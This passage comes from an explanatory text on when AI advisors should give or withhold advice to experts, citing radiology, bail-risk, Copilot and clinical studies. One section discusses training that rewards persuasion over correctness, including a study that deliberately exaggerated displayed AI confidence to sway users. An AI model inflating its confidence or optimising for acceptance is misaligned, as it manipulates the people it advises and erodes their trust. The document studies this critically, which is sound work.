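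The time a programmer spends on a suggestion is hard to measure, partly because a log records when the suggestion appeared and when the programmer next pressed a key, but not what happened in between. The programmer may have been studying the suggestion, reading documentation or thinking about something else. Hospitals have the same problem when they time radiologists from software logs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined an AI that flags possible blood clots in the lungs. The median time to finalize a report was 9.1 minutes, but the mean was 53.9 minutes. The longest times probably include other patients, phone calls and breaks, since radiologists rarely spend hours on one scan.

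The choice between mean and median matters when setting α. Suppose nine contradictions take one minute each and a tenth takes 31 minutes. The median is one minute, but the specialist has lost 40 minutes in total, an average of four per contradiction. If the specialist spent all 31 minutes on the scan, the hospital should use the mean. If some of that time was a lunch break, the hospital should exclude the break. Agarwal and colleagues recorded active time partly for this reason, and even then the spread between readings was almost as large as the average.

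A rule that weighs the expert's time against the benefit of advice still works when the time is unpredictable. If contradictions take anywhere from one to ten minutes and nobody can tell in advance which will be slow, the advisor should use the average for all of them. It loses only the chance to withhold the slow ones, which matters little when the advice is valuable. At the earlier rate of 100 minutes per wrong decision, ten minutes equal 0.1 of a wrong decision, so advice expected to prevent 0.3 of one is worth giving even if it turns out to be slow. Advice expected to prevent only 0.05 may or may not turn out to be worth the time, and a designer should not expect any formula to sort such cases reliably.

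### How AI changes the amount of reading in breast screening

The largest body of evidence on solving time comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The second reading catches cancers the first missed, but it doubles the work. Wolczynski and colleagues note that cost has kept most American clinics from adopting double reading.

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers and double reading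 found 73.8%.

In interim results for about 80,000 women, radiologists did 46,345 readings instead of 83,231, a reduction of 44%. If a reading takes one minute, the 36,886 readings saved amount to about 615 hours. But the trial counted readings rather than minutes, so the actual time saved depends on how long radiologists spent on the remaining readings. They may have looked longer at mammograms with high scores, where the AI also marked suspicious areas.

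In this trial the AI never left a case without a score. A German study called PRAIM comes closer to an advisor that abstains. Eisemann and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and they could choose whether to use the AI. Its behaviour depended on how sure it was:

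- If a mammogram looked very unlikely to show cancer, the AI labelled it normal before the radiologist opened it.
- If a mammogram looked highly suspicious, the AI waited. It raised an alert only if the radiologist had judged the mammogram to be normal.
- On the rest, roughly 40%, the AI gave no label.

The system therefore used AI-first advice for the easy cases, expert-first advice for the alarming ones and silence in between. Radiologists read the unlabelled mammograms without advice. They spent about 43% less time on mammograms labelled normal than on the others, although easy mammograms would have been quicker to read anyway. Cancer was also rare among those labelled normal. Radiologists overruled a normal label and went on to find cancer in 20 women, out of roughly 1,750 cancers in the whole AI group. The AI's silence in the middle range left radiologists' time for the mammograms where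 they could make a difference.

The alerts allow a rough check on whether contradictions were worth their cost. The AI raised 3,959 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 (27%), and these led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 19 alerts raised. Even if each alert took four minutes at 2 euros a minute, the reading time would cost about 155 euros per cancer diagnosed. Further examinations of women who turned out to be healthy would add to that cost, and the second radiologist might have caught some of the cancers without the alert. Still, the alerts seem worth the radiologist's time for any plausible cost of a missed cancer.

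Overall, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the group with AI, compared with 5.7 in the group without it. Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, this is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but they could only adjust for what they measured.

### Why the remaining cases take longer

An AI that handles the easy cases raises the average difficulty of those left for people. Suppose a specialist averages eight minutes per scan on 800 easy scans and 18 minutes per scan on 200 hard ones. If the AI decides the easy scans, the specialist reads 80% fewer scans but spends only 64% less time reading.

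The designer also has to use the λ for the hard scans, which is 0.18 at 100 minutes per wrong decision. If the specialist gets 80% of the hard scans right, the AI should decide one alone when its confidence is at least 0.62. A designer who used the overall averages of 90% accuracy and ten minutes (λ = 0.1) would set the threshold at 0.8 and send the specialist too many scans.

The remaining cases are harder for people to varying degrees. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had members of the public judge whether statements were true. For people who could not see the AI's assessment, the statements it was confident about were only slightly easier than the rest. In that task, the statements that were hard for the AI overlapped rather little with those that were hard for people, so people could still judge some of the uncertain cases the AI left to them.

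### Queues and tired readers

Hard cases also take longer to clear, so other cases have to wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses a language model that passes doubtful questions to a group of experts. The total loss is the sum of the losses from the model's wrong answers, expert reviews, and every period that a question spends in the queue. The model should defer a question only when its expected error exceeds the full loss from deferral, including the delay it causes for later questions.

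The AI should answer at lower confidence when the expert's queue is longer. Suppose, for simplicity, that experts are always right, a review is 0.1 times as bad as a wrong decision, and each case already in the queue adds a wait that is 0.01 times as bad. With an empty queue, the AI should answer when its confidence is at least 0.9. With ten cases waiting, the wait adds 0.1, so the threshold falls to 0.8. With 30 waiting, it falls to 0.6. If new cases keep arriving, each deferral delays them too, so the threshold should be even lower.

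In simulations with medical exam questions, Saketos and colleagues compared a rule that took the queue into account with one that ignored it. The queue-aware rule had no advantage when the experts cleared every question before the next one arrived. When they worked more slowly than that, taking the queue into account was essential to keeping the cost down. A small clinic that sends a few scans a day to a specialist can probably use a fixed λ, but an emergency department can't.

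A queue has the opposite effect on an expert-first advisor, which should contradict the expert less often. If 12 patients are waiting and the AI raises a contradiction that takes five minutes, the patients together wait an extra hour. The queue therefore raises α as well as λ.

The expert's accuracy may also change over the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. For every 1,000 healthy women, false alarms rose from 173 to 283. Late morning is early for a radiologist to be exhausted, so fatigue may not fully explain the rise.

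The fatigue-aware method described earlier estimates an expert's accuracy from the amount of work already done. This assumes that accuracy follows a regular pattern, but a radiologist might get worse all morning and recover after lunch. The AI in Mou and colleagues' method instead uses the expert's recent results. If the expert has made several mistakes in a row, the AI handles more cases itself, whatever the time of day. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, this method was consistently more accurate than one that ignored time. The experts in these tests were simulated, although some followed the accuracy curves of real people.

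The method requires prompt feedback on whether the expert was right. In radiology the answer may come from a biopsy weeks later, too late to adjust for a radiologist who was tired that morning. Mou and colleagues also tested delayed, wrong and missing feedback, but a hospital would probably need a quicker signal, such as a colleague's second reading of a few scans or test cases with known answers. Cases the AI decides alone also provide no information about the expert. An expert-first advisor has an advantage here because the specialist records a judgment on every scan.

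### Choosing which contradictions to show when time is short

So far we have judged each contradiction separately, by comparing its benefit with the burden it puts on the specialist. This works if the specialist always has time for the advice. When time is limited, considering one piece of advice can leave too little time for another.

Suppose a specialist has five minutes left in a shift, and the AI has three contradictions to raise. The benefit of raising each one is the expected number of wrong decisions it would prevent.

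| Contradiction | Time | Benefit | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 minutes | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| B | 2 minutes | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 2 minutes | 0.12 | 0.06 |

At 100 minutes per wrong decision, all three contradictions are worth far more than the time they take, so they all pass the usual test. But the specialist can weigh either A alone or both B and C. Together, B and C prevent 0.32 of a wrong decision in four minutes, compared with 0.30 for A. An advisor that showed the most valuable contradiction first would therefore pick A, the worse option.

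This happens because each minute now counts for more. The five minutes for A would normally count as 0.05, but they now displace advice worth 0.32, so they count as 0.32. A specialist with nine minutes could weigh all three, and each minute would count at the usual rate again.

In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) prove a general rule for a similar problem, in which an AI may ask an expert for extra information on a limited share of cases. The AI should ask only where the expected improvement exceeds a cutoff, which depends on that share. If it may ask about 10% of cases, it should choose the 10% with the largest expected improvement. A busier expert can be asked about fewer cases, which raises the cutoff, so nobody has to put a value on the expert's time.

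A single cutoff works because every question uses the same share of the budget. When the times differ, the AI can start with the questions that offer the highest benefit per minute. This usually works well over a whole day, but it can fail when only a few minutes are left. If the AI had only A and B to raise, it would pick B and have three minutes left, too few for A, even though showing A would have prevented more errors.

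The advisor also has to know in advance how long the specialist will need to settle each contradiction, and the Copilot data suggest that it often won't. It may be enough to sort contradictions into broad groups, such as those the specialist can settle by looking at one marked spot and those that require a comparison with earlier scans. A hospital can also relax the limit. For example, if A concerns a patient whose treatment starts next week, the AI can raise it tomorrow.

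### When confident advice makes people work less

All these calculations treat the expert's effort as something the AI uses up or saves. People also decide for themselves how hard to work, and their decision may depend on what the AI tells them.

In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky recorded how long people spent on each statement, whether they clicked a link to search for it, and whether they reported using an outside source. People put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction, such as a 95% probability that a statement was true, than when it gave an uncertain one. The lower effort hardly affected the quality of their own information, and the advice more than offset the loss. People who saw the AI's probabilities got 72.3% of the statements right, compared with 68.9% for those who did not.

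People put less work into forming their own impressions, but they still relied on them too much. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had copied its answer.

Recruiters seem to have reacted more strongly. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each, some with AI recommendations. According to Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, the task was to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, and recruiters with a better AI did worse than those with a poorer one. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed the recommendations without thinking, while those with the poorer AI stayed alert. A better advisor can therefore make the team perform worse if people stop checking its advice.

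The two results are compatible, since the tasks, the people and the AI systems all differed, but they mean that a shorter reading is not always a net benefit. Suppose confident advice cuts a reading from ten minutes to six, and saving those four minutes is worth as much as avoiding 0.04 wrong decisions. The specialist would catch 60% of the AI's mistakes with a full reading, but only 20% with the shorter one. If the AI is wrong on 5% of these scans, the shorter reading lets through an extra 0.02 errors per scan, and the time saved outweighs them. If the AI is wrong on 15%, the extra errors rise to 0.06 per scan and outweigh the time saved.

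Having the expert read each scan before the AI advises may not fully protect the expert's accuracy, *e*. A specialist who expects the AI to catch any mistake might give the first reading less attention, which would make *e* lower than it was before the AI was introduced. A hospital that measured *e* from old records would then overestimate it, and its advisor would withhold advice on scans where the specialist now needs help.

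## Training an advisor to know when to withhold advice

To decide whether contradicting the expert is worth the expert's time, an advisor must estimate, for each new case, how likely its advice is to be right and how likely the expert is to adopt it. TeamRules, a method that Wolczynski and colleagues introduced in 2022 and revised in 2024, learns to estimate correctness from cases with known outcomes and adoption from one expert's responses to earlier advice. It then searches for the set of rules that would give that expert the lowest total team loss. This loss counts every case, with or without advice, so the same search determines what the advisor recommends and when it withholds advice.

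### Recording how the expert decides and takes advice

A hospital would collect the data on old scans with known diagnoses, so that mistakes can't harm anyone. In the 2024 procedure of Wolczynski and colleagues, the expert works through these practice cases with an ordinary AI model:

1. The specialist reads a scan alone and records a decision and a confidence in it.
2. The AI, which a developer has trained only for accuracy, shows its own answer and confidence.
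3. If the two disagree, the specialist either keeps the first decision or adopts the AI's, and the hospital records the choice.

The hospital fits an acceptance model to the recorded responses to estimate *r* from the specialist's confidence and the AI's. The specialist's confidence ratings don't have to be accurate, since misplaced confidence also leads people to reject advice. Only disagreements provide examples for this model, so training it takes many practice scans. If the AI contradicts the specialist on one scan in ten, 500 practice scans yield 50 examples.

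The acceptance model does not need to be very accurate. In the 2022 tests, Wolczynski and colleagues trained it on fewer and fewer responses, with α at 0.3. TeamRules generally outperformed a version without an acceptance model until the acceptance model's accuracy fell to somewhere between 60% and 85%, depending on the setting. The 2024 paper adds a safeguard that tests the finished advisor on a separate set of old cases and discards it if the expert does better alone. Without that step, a very inaccurate acceptance model sometimes produced an advisor that did harm.

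### Searching for a set of rules

TeamRules gives its advice as if-then rules, such as this invented one, "if the patient is over 55 and has chest pain during exercise, then disease". If 40 patients in the training data match this rule and 34 of them have the disease, the advisor states a confidence of 85%. A doctor can easily inspect and dispute a rule this short.

The advisor gives no advice if no rule matches the patient. It also gives none if a rule matches but the advice would not lower the expected loss, given how likely the doctor is to adopt it and the penalty for contradicting the doctor.

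This check is weak because Wolczynski and colleagues estimate the probability of disease from the patient's data alone, which ignores the evidence in the doctor's own judgment. Suppose the chance of disease is 40% based on the data, but a doctor who is right 95% of the time has answered "no". If the doctor's errors are unrelated to the data, the chance of disease is now only about 3%. This is again the difference between *p* and *q*, and an advisor that treats them as the same will contradict good doctors too often.

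The search for rules partly makes up for this, because it scores each set of rules on the real outcomes and the doctor's real decisions. It uses simulated annealing, a method of trial and error that becomes stricter as it goes on:

1. Start with no rules, so that the expert decides everything alone.
2. Pick a training case at random, with a higher chance for cases that add more to the loss.
3. If a rule gives bad advice on that case, remove or replace it. If the expert was wrong and no rule matched, add one that would have helped.
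4. Recalculate the total team loss over all the training cases, and keep the change if the loss has fallen.
5. If the loss has risen, usually undo the change but sometimes keep it, more often early in the search than late.

The 2024 version repeats this 2,000 times and returns the best set it found. Keeping a few bad changes helps because a rule may become useful only after another is removed, and a search that accepted only improvements would never reach that point.

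The search keeps rules that help one particular expert, even if they are poor rules in general. The 2022 paper demonstrates this with points on a two-by-two checkerboard, where the colour of a point's square determines its class. Each rule could use only one coordinate, so no set of rules could do better than chance on its own. The simulated expert was always right on one side of the board's diagonal and right 80% of the time on the other, and adopted advice only on the weaker side. TeamRules still cut the expert's error rate from 9.3% to 6.3%, because its advice on the stronger side made no difference and the search could choose rules that worked on the weaker side. An advisor built from the same kind of rules to be as accurate as possible everywhere, and to give advice on every case, raised the error rate to 12.8%.

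### Results on heart disease, loans and staff turnover

Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on three practical tasks: diagnosing heart disease, judging loan applications and predicting which employees will leave. The heart and loan records are real, but the employee records are fictional, and a computer program simulated every expert. In the 2024 tests, some of these experts made most of their errors on one group, such as heart patients under 50, while others made most of theirs on cases that were easy for an AI. The experts' overall accuracy ranged from 70% to 83%.

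Wolczynski and colleagues compared TeamRules with an advisor that always gives advice and with three reduced versions of TeamRules. One version assumes that the expert will adopt all advice, one sets the reconciliation cost to zero, and one does both. All four alternatives could leave the expert worse off than working alone, but TeamRules avoided this in the main tests. On one heart disease task, the expert was right 83% of the time and the always-advising advisor 78%, and this advisor did harm even when reconciling contradictions took no effort. With α between 0.6 and 1, where almost no advice can be worth the effort, TeamRules mostly stopped giving advice.

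One result in the 2022 tests favours always giving advice. The table shows the share of wrong final decisions on the loan data when contradictions carry no penalty. The reduced version tested uses the expert's past decisions but ignores acceptance and effort.

| Where the expert adopts advice | Expert alone | Always-on advisor | Reduced version | TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only where their own accuracy is low | 0.229 | 0.100 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
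| In a mixture of places | 0.229 | 0.241 | 0.215 | 0.211 |
| Only where their own accuracy is high | 0.220 | 0.412 | 0.252 | 0.220 |

The first expert filters advice perfectly and effortlessly, so withholding it cannot improve the outcome. TeamRules must learn when to give advice from limited data, and it sometimes withholds advice that this expert would have used well. With the same kind of expert, the always-on advisor also performed best on two of the other four datasets. On the employee records, the reduced version had a lower loss than TeamRules (0.083 against 0.101).

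The other two rows show how much the always-on advisor depends on the expert's judgment. With the first expert, it leads to one fewer wrong decision in 90 than TeamRules does, but with the third it nearly doubles the expert's errors. A hospital that doesn't know which kind of specialist it has therefore risks much less with TeamRules than with the always-on advisor.

Real experts would probably reduce TeamRules' advantage. Given a random accepted recommendation and a random rejected one, the acceptance model in the main 2024 tests gave the accepted one the higher probability more than 90% of the time. When Mozannar and colleagues built a similar model for real programmers, the figure was 78%. The simulated experts followed a fixed formula based on two confidence ratings, but a real specialist may also be tired, distracted or annoyed by the last alert. The heart disease results also come from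 only 127 test patients.

### Advising an overconfident expert

One of the 2024 paper's two case studies simulates a heart specialist who is right on 90% of men and 60% of women, but is 97.5% confident about both. Overall accuracy is 87.5%, which implies that only about one patient in twelve is a woman, yet women account for more than a quarter of the errors. With α at 0.1, the advisor has to correct at least one decision, net of any it makes wrong, for every ten times it contradicts the specialist.

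This small group accounted for 65% of the cases in which TeamRules contradicted the expert. TeamRules also chose rules with higher accuracy and higher stated confidence, because weaker advice was unlikely to sway such a self-assured expert. In cases involving women, the expert was nearly twice as likely to adopt advice from TeamRules as from the always-on advisor. The always-on advisor contradicted the expert more often, mostly about men, and the effort this took outweighed the benefit of the few errors it corrected.

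Wolczynski and colleagues also tried a second expert with the same accuracy but only 60.5% confidence about women. TeamRules gave this expert more advice about women and included rules with lower confidence, because the expert was willing to take advice. TeamRules and the other advisors added more value for this expert than for the overconfident one. The two experts make the same mistakes, so an advisor trained only on their diagnoses would advise them the same way.

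### Preventing misses at the price of false alarms

In the other case study, a missed case of heart disease counts three times as much as a false alarm, and contradictions carry no penalty. The simulated expert is right about 60% of younger patients with the disease and 95% of all other patients. The expert is more willing to accept advice that a patient has the disease than advice that the patient does not.

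TeamRules added value of 0.122 per patient and the always-on advisor 0.002, measured in false alarms. Yet the expert made 17.6% more errors with TeamRules than alone. The published figures imply roughly these results for every 1,000 patients:

| | Missed disease | False alarms | All errors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 104 | 22 | 126 | 334 |
| With the always-on advisor | 77 | 101 | 178 | 332 |
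| With TeamRules | 31 | 117 | 148 | 210 |

TeamRules prevented 73 misses but added about 95 false alarms. The advice was therefore beneficial if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, but it would have done harm if the two were equally bad. The hospital has to be sure of this ratio before training, because the search builds it into the rules. A hospital that monitored only the error rate would conclude that the advisor had failed, since total errors rose.

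When the advisor contradicted the expert, it was right only 35% of the time. If a miss counts three times as much as a false alarm and effort is not counted, a warning of disease is worth giving when it has more than a 25% chance of being right, so 35% is enough on average. For older patients, however, the advisor's contradictions were right only 15% of the time, and the expert did slightly worse with TeamRules than without advice. The expert was already right on 95% of these patients. A check that ignores the expert's judgment would be likely to fail in this way, although the small amount of training data may also have contributed.

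### Learning when to advise from real decisions

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2023) tested a simpler method on real people. Participants estimated the risk that a defendant released before trial would commit another crime or fail to appear in court. An algorithm trained on 47,141 past cases made its own estimate. After the participant gave a first answer, a separate program, the advising policy, decided whether to show them the algorithm's estimate.

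They trained the policy on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment. They labeled an estimate "advise" if the algorithm had been closer to the truth than the person, which happened in a third of cases, and "don't advise" otherwise. The policy therefore did not account for the effort of reconsidering or the chance that the person would adopt the advice.

In the new experiment, 1,096 online workers each assessed 50 defendants. The table gives the results for five groups, which differed in when they saw the algorithm's estimate. The score is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all estimates, so higher is better. For the two error rates, an estimate above 30% counts as "high risk".

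| When people saw the estimate | Score | Harmless defendants rated high risk | Risky defendants rated low risk | Estimates adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 38% | 42% | 31% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 39% | 44% | 68% |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.781 | 23% | 51% | 74% |
| Only when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 20% | 38% | 72% |

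The learned policy showed the estimate in 37% of cases and led to better scores than showing it every time. Showing it less often doesn't explain the improvement by itself, since people who saw the estimate at random times did worse than those who always saw it. The last row gives the score with the best possible timing, which requires knowing the outcome in advance. The learned policy achieved about a fifth of the improvement possible between always showing the estimate and showing it with the best timing.

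It also changed the kind of mistake people made. Fewer harmless defendants received a high-risk rating, but about half of the defendants who went on to break their release terms received a low-risk one. A court might or might not want that tradeoff, and nobody had chosen it, because the training label was based only on which estimate was closer. With TeamRules, the designer at least has to state how bad each error is.

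The last column of the table shows that people adopted 31% of the estimates when they saw all of them, but 68% when they saw some at random. Noti and Chen point out that their design can't isolate the cause. If scarcity is even part of the cause, an acceptance model fitted to data from an advisor that always speaks, as in TeamRules, will underestimate how often people accept advice from a selective one. With α at 0.1, advice would need a 66% chance of being right if *r* is 0.31, but only 57% if *r* is 0.68. The advisor would then withhold useful advice because its model didn't account for people becoming more willing to accept advice when they see less of it. A hospital could avoid this by refitting the acceptance model after the selective advisor has been in use for a while.

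Expert accuracy can also shift, because an advisor that always gives advice can weaken the independent judgment it is supposed to complement. People who never saw the algorithm's estimates gave a risk of zero in 10.5% of cases, and those answers were unusually accurate. The algorithm never gave a zero, and people who saw all its estimates almost never gave one in their own first answers. With the learned policy, people still gave a zero 11% of the time.

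### Hiding code suggestions that programmers would reject

The largest set of real responses comes from GitHub Copilot. Mozannar and colleagues recorded 168,807 suggestions to 535 programmers at Microsoft over two weeks and trained a model to predict which ones the programmers would accept. The model uses the code so far, the current suggestion and how the programmer responded to the last few suggestions.

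Their system works in two stages. The first uses only the code and the programmer's recent behaviour. If these make rejection nearly certain, perhaps because the programmer has just turned down 30 suggestions in a row, the system doesn't generate a suggestion, which saves computing time. Otherwise it generates one, estimates the chance of acceptance again and hides the suggestion if that chance is too low.

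Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on recorded sessions that they had kept out of the training data, where programmers accepted 22.5% of suggestions. For every 1,000 suggestions, a cautious setting and a stricter one would have had these effects:

| Setting | Hidden | Of these, rejected anyway | Of these, accepted | Acceptance rate for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 0 | – | – | 22.5% |
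| Cautious | 253 | 240 | 13 | 28% |
| Strict | 529 | 483 | 46 | 38% |

(For the strict setting, the paper gives an acceptance rate of 46%, but its formula subtracts too few of the accepted suggestions that the system would have hidden.)

The cautious setting hides a quarter of all suggestions, including about 6% of the ones programmers wanted. The strict setting hides half of all suggestions, including 20% of the wanted ones. Which setting is better depends on how long a useless suggestion takes to read and how much time a useful one saves, and the acceptance model estimates neither. The test replays old sessions, so it can't show whether programmers would have finished their work sooner.

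The log omits much of what determines acceptance. In a smaller study, 21 programmers watched recordings of their own sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment, such as checking a suggestion or thinking about what to write next. A model predicted 84% of their responses correctly with these labels, compared with 62% without them. A specialist's state of mind may matter as much, and an advisor that records only the scan and a confidence rating would not capture it.

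### Choosing between an answer, a hint and silence

TeamRules and the Copilot filter either give their advice or withhold it. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes a system by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos that can also give part of an explanation and leave the person to work out the rest. The system uses reinforcement learning to choose the form of help based on the AI's confidence, the person's current skill and how much the person enjoys thinking hard.

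In two online experiments with 316 and 964 participants, people chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. Participants whose AI advisor had been trained to maximize accuracy made significantly better choices than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases, the person and the AI together also did better than either did alone.

The designer can instead train such a system to help people learn the task, but that is harder. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that policies learned from records of earlier interactions consistently improved accuracy but improved learning only in specific instances. Total team loss does not measure learning at all. If a specialist would become more accurate by struggling with some scans alone, training an advisor only on current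 decisions does not reward it for allowing that.

### Does the training reward persuasion?

Any method that counts acceptance as a success can end up favouring advice that people like over advice that is right. Mozannar and colleagues tested their acceptance model on correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cutting each solution off at every possible point and checking which fragment the model rated highest. Ideally, the whole solution would have come first. But once the first line or more of code was in place, the top-rated fragment for over 60 problems lay within the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it was a single word or symbol. A programmer is more likely to accept one obvious word than seven lines that might contain a mistake, so a system that maximizes acceptance would offer fragments too short to be useful. The model's preference for short fragments may partly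 reflect the suggestions that Copilot happened to show during data collection.

A radiology advisor trained with the same reward would learn to contradict specialists who were already unsure and to withhold advice from confident ones, regardless of who was right.

TeamRules has some protection, because its loss counts wrong final decisions. When both kinds of error are equally bad, making advice more persuasive lowers the loss only if the advice is more likely right than wrong. But the loss can still prefer the less accurate of two rules. Suppose each of these rules would produce 100 contradictions:

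| | Right | Adopted | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate rule | 70 | 40% | 28 | 12 | 16 |
| Persuasive rule | 60 | 90% | 54 | 36 | 18 |

TeamRules would choose the persuasive rule, which corrects more errors overall but also causes the specialist to make three times as many new ones as the accurate rule does. But if both rules are right five percentage points less often than the training data suggested, the net improvement falls to 12 for the accurate rule and 9 for the persuasive one, making the accurate rule the better choice.

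Doctors may also trust the confidence that TeamRules displays more than they should. In the case study where misses were serious, the advisor's stated confidence averaged 87% when it contradicted the doctor, but it was right 35% of the time. Wolczynski and colleagues calculate this confidence as a rule's success rate over all the training patients who match it, including the many on whom the doctor would have agreed with the rule. A doctor who sees the figure beside a contradiction will naturally take it as the chance that the contradiction is right.

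Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), deliberately exaggerated the confidence displayed with advice. Their participants judged paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and people's incomes, then saw advice and could revise their answers. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants. People changed their answers only about half the time, even though the advice was right more often than they were. Vodrahalli and colleagues modelled these reactions and searched for the change to the displayed confidence that would make the final answers most accurate. That change made nearly all the advice look more certain than it was.

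New participants who saw the exaggerated confidence did better on almost every task. When the experiment was repeated with British participants on the paintings and photographs, final accuracy was about five percentage points higher with exaggerated confidence than with honest confidence.

This worked because people were ignoring advice that was usually better than their own judgment. The gains were largest on the two tasks where the advice was right about 90% of the time. Exaggeration could do harm when the person advised is an accurate expert. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 80% of scans and the specialist on 90%, so the AI is right in only 80 of the 260 cases where it contradicts the specialist. If exaggeration raised the specialist's probability of accepting the advice from 0.5 to 0.7, the advice would add 70 errors instead of 50.

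Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead its users and warn that the method isn't suitable for practical use. They tested no professionals, and each participant answered only 32 questions without learning which advice had been wrong. A specialist who used such an advisor for a year might notice that answers marked with 95% confidence were wrong far more than 5% of the time. The specialist would have reason to discount all the confidence levels it displayed, including the accurate ones.

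Noti and Chen avoid the problem by training the two parts separately. Their risk algorithm learns only to predict outcomes, and the advising policy can show or hide its estimates but not alter them. They argue that a single system trained end to end might learn to bias its estimates to influence the person. The drawback of separate training is that the algorithm can't specialize in the cases where a particular expert is weak, which is how TeamRules helped the overconfident heart specialist. A hospital could keep that specialization and remove one source of misplaced trust by displaying how often a rule has been right when it contradicted this doctor. In the case study, the doctor would have seen about 35% instead of 87%, which is still a good reason to order another test when a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm.

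## Choosing what the expert sees when the AI abstains

The formulas for when to give advice compare how an expert would decide with and without it. A hospital usually estimates how its specialists decide without advice from old cases, which they read before they had an AI. This assumes that a specialist decides the same way when the AI abstains as when there is no AI. But a specialist who knows that the AI has analysed the scan may wonder why it gave no answer, and may change the diagnosis as a result.

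### What an expert can learn from silence

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the AI abstains on 10% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones. It then abstains on 20 ill patients and 240 healthy ones, so about 8% of the patients it abstains on are ill. When the AI abstains, a doctor who knows these abstention rates should lower the estimated chance of illness from 20% to about 8% before considering other evidence.

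The same inference would be wrong if the AI abstained in a different pattern. If it abstains on 30% of both ill and healthy patients, a patient without advice still has a 20% chance of being ill. If it abstains on 30% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, 60 of the 140 patients without advice are ill, which is 43%. A doctor who still took abstention as a sign of health would send many of these ill patients home.

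In the German breast-screening study, the AI left doubtful mammograms unlabelled, so an unlabelled mammogram was more worrying than one labelled normal. Radiologists may easily read an unlabelled mammogram as normal, because they are used to software that marks only suspicious spots.

### Missed treatments when the model defers

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested how 259 clinicians in nine US states respond when an AI withholds a prediction. The clinicians had to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or COPD (a chronic lung disease). Each cause has its own standard treatment. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, so each case requires three separate yes/no decisions.

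The 45 cases came from real patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to settle the diagnosis. Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. The clinicians then learned about an AI that scored each of the three conditions from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely), and treated the other six patients with its help. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead them. A clinician in the second group could see scores for heart failure and COPD but only the message for pneumonia.

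The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose 28 of the AI's 135 scores to withhold. Only about 11% of those 28 were right. No real advisor can identify its own mistakes this well, so a hospital should expect a smaller benefit from withholding. The design has the advantage of separating the clinicians' reaction to the message from the quality of the rule that triggers it.

The table gives the results for these 28 items.

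| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, if the condition was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, if the condition was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Right diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False diagnosis, if the condition was absent | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnosis, if the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

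Withholding the misleading scores brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but missed treatments remained as common as when clinicians saw the scores. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% is statistically significant, while the drop in overall treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% is not.

How much the withholding helped depends on how harmful a missed treatment is. In 100 such decisions, with the condition present in half, clinicians would make on average 35.5 errors without AI, 48 after seeing the misleading scores, and 41.5 after seeing the message. The message therefore undoes about half of the harm from the misleading scores if all errors are equally bad, but only about a quarter if a missed treatment is three times as bad as an unnecessary one. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may well be the more dangerous error in respiratory failure.

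One of the two explanations they suggest is that clinicians took the message to mean that the AI had found no sign of the condition. Everyone in this group had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing, but people can pass such a check and still misread the message a few cases later.

The other explanation is that the AI withheld only part of its output. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily and seems to explain the patient's breathlessness. The clinician may then treat only the heart failure and miss the pneumonia. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by withholding all three scores for some patients. If missed treatments still rose, the scores left on the screen could not be the cause.

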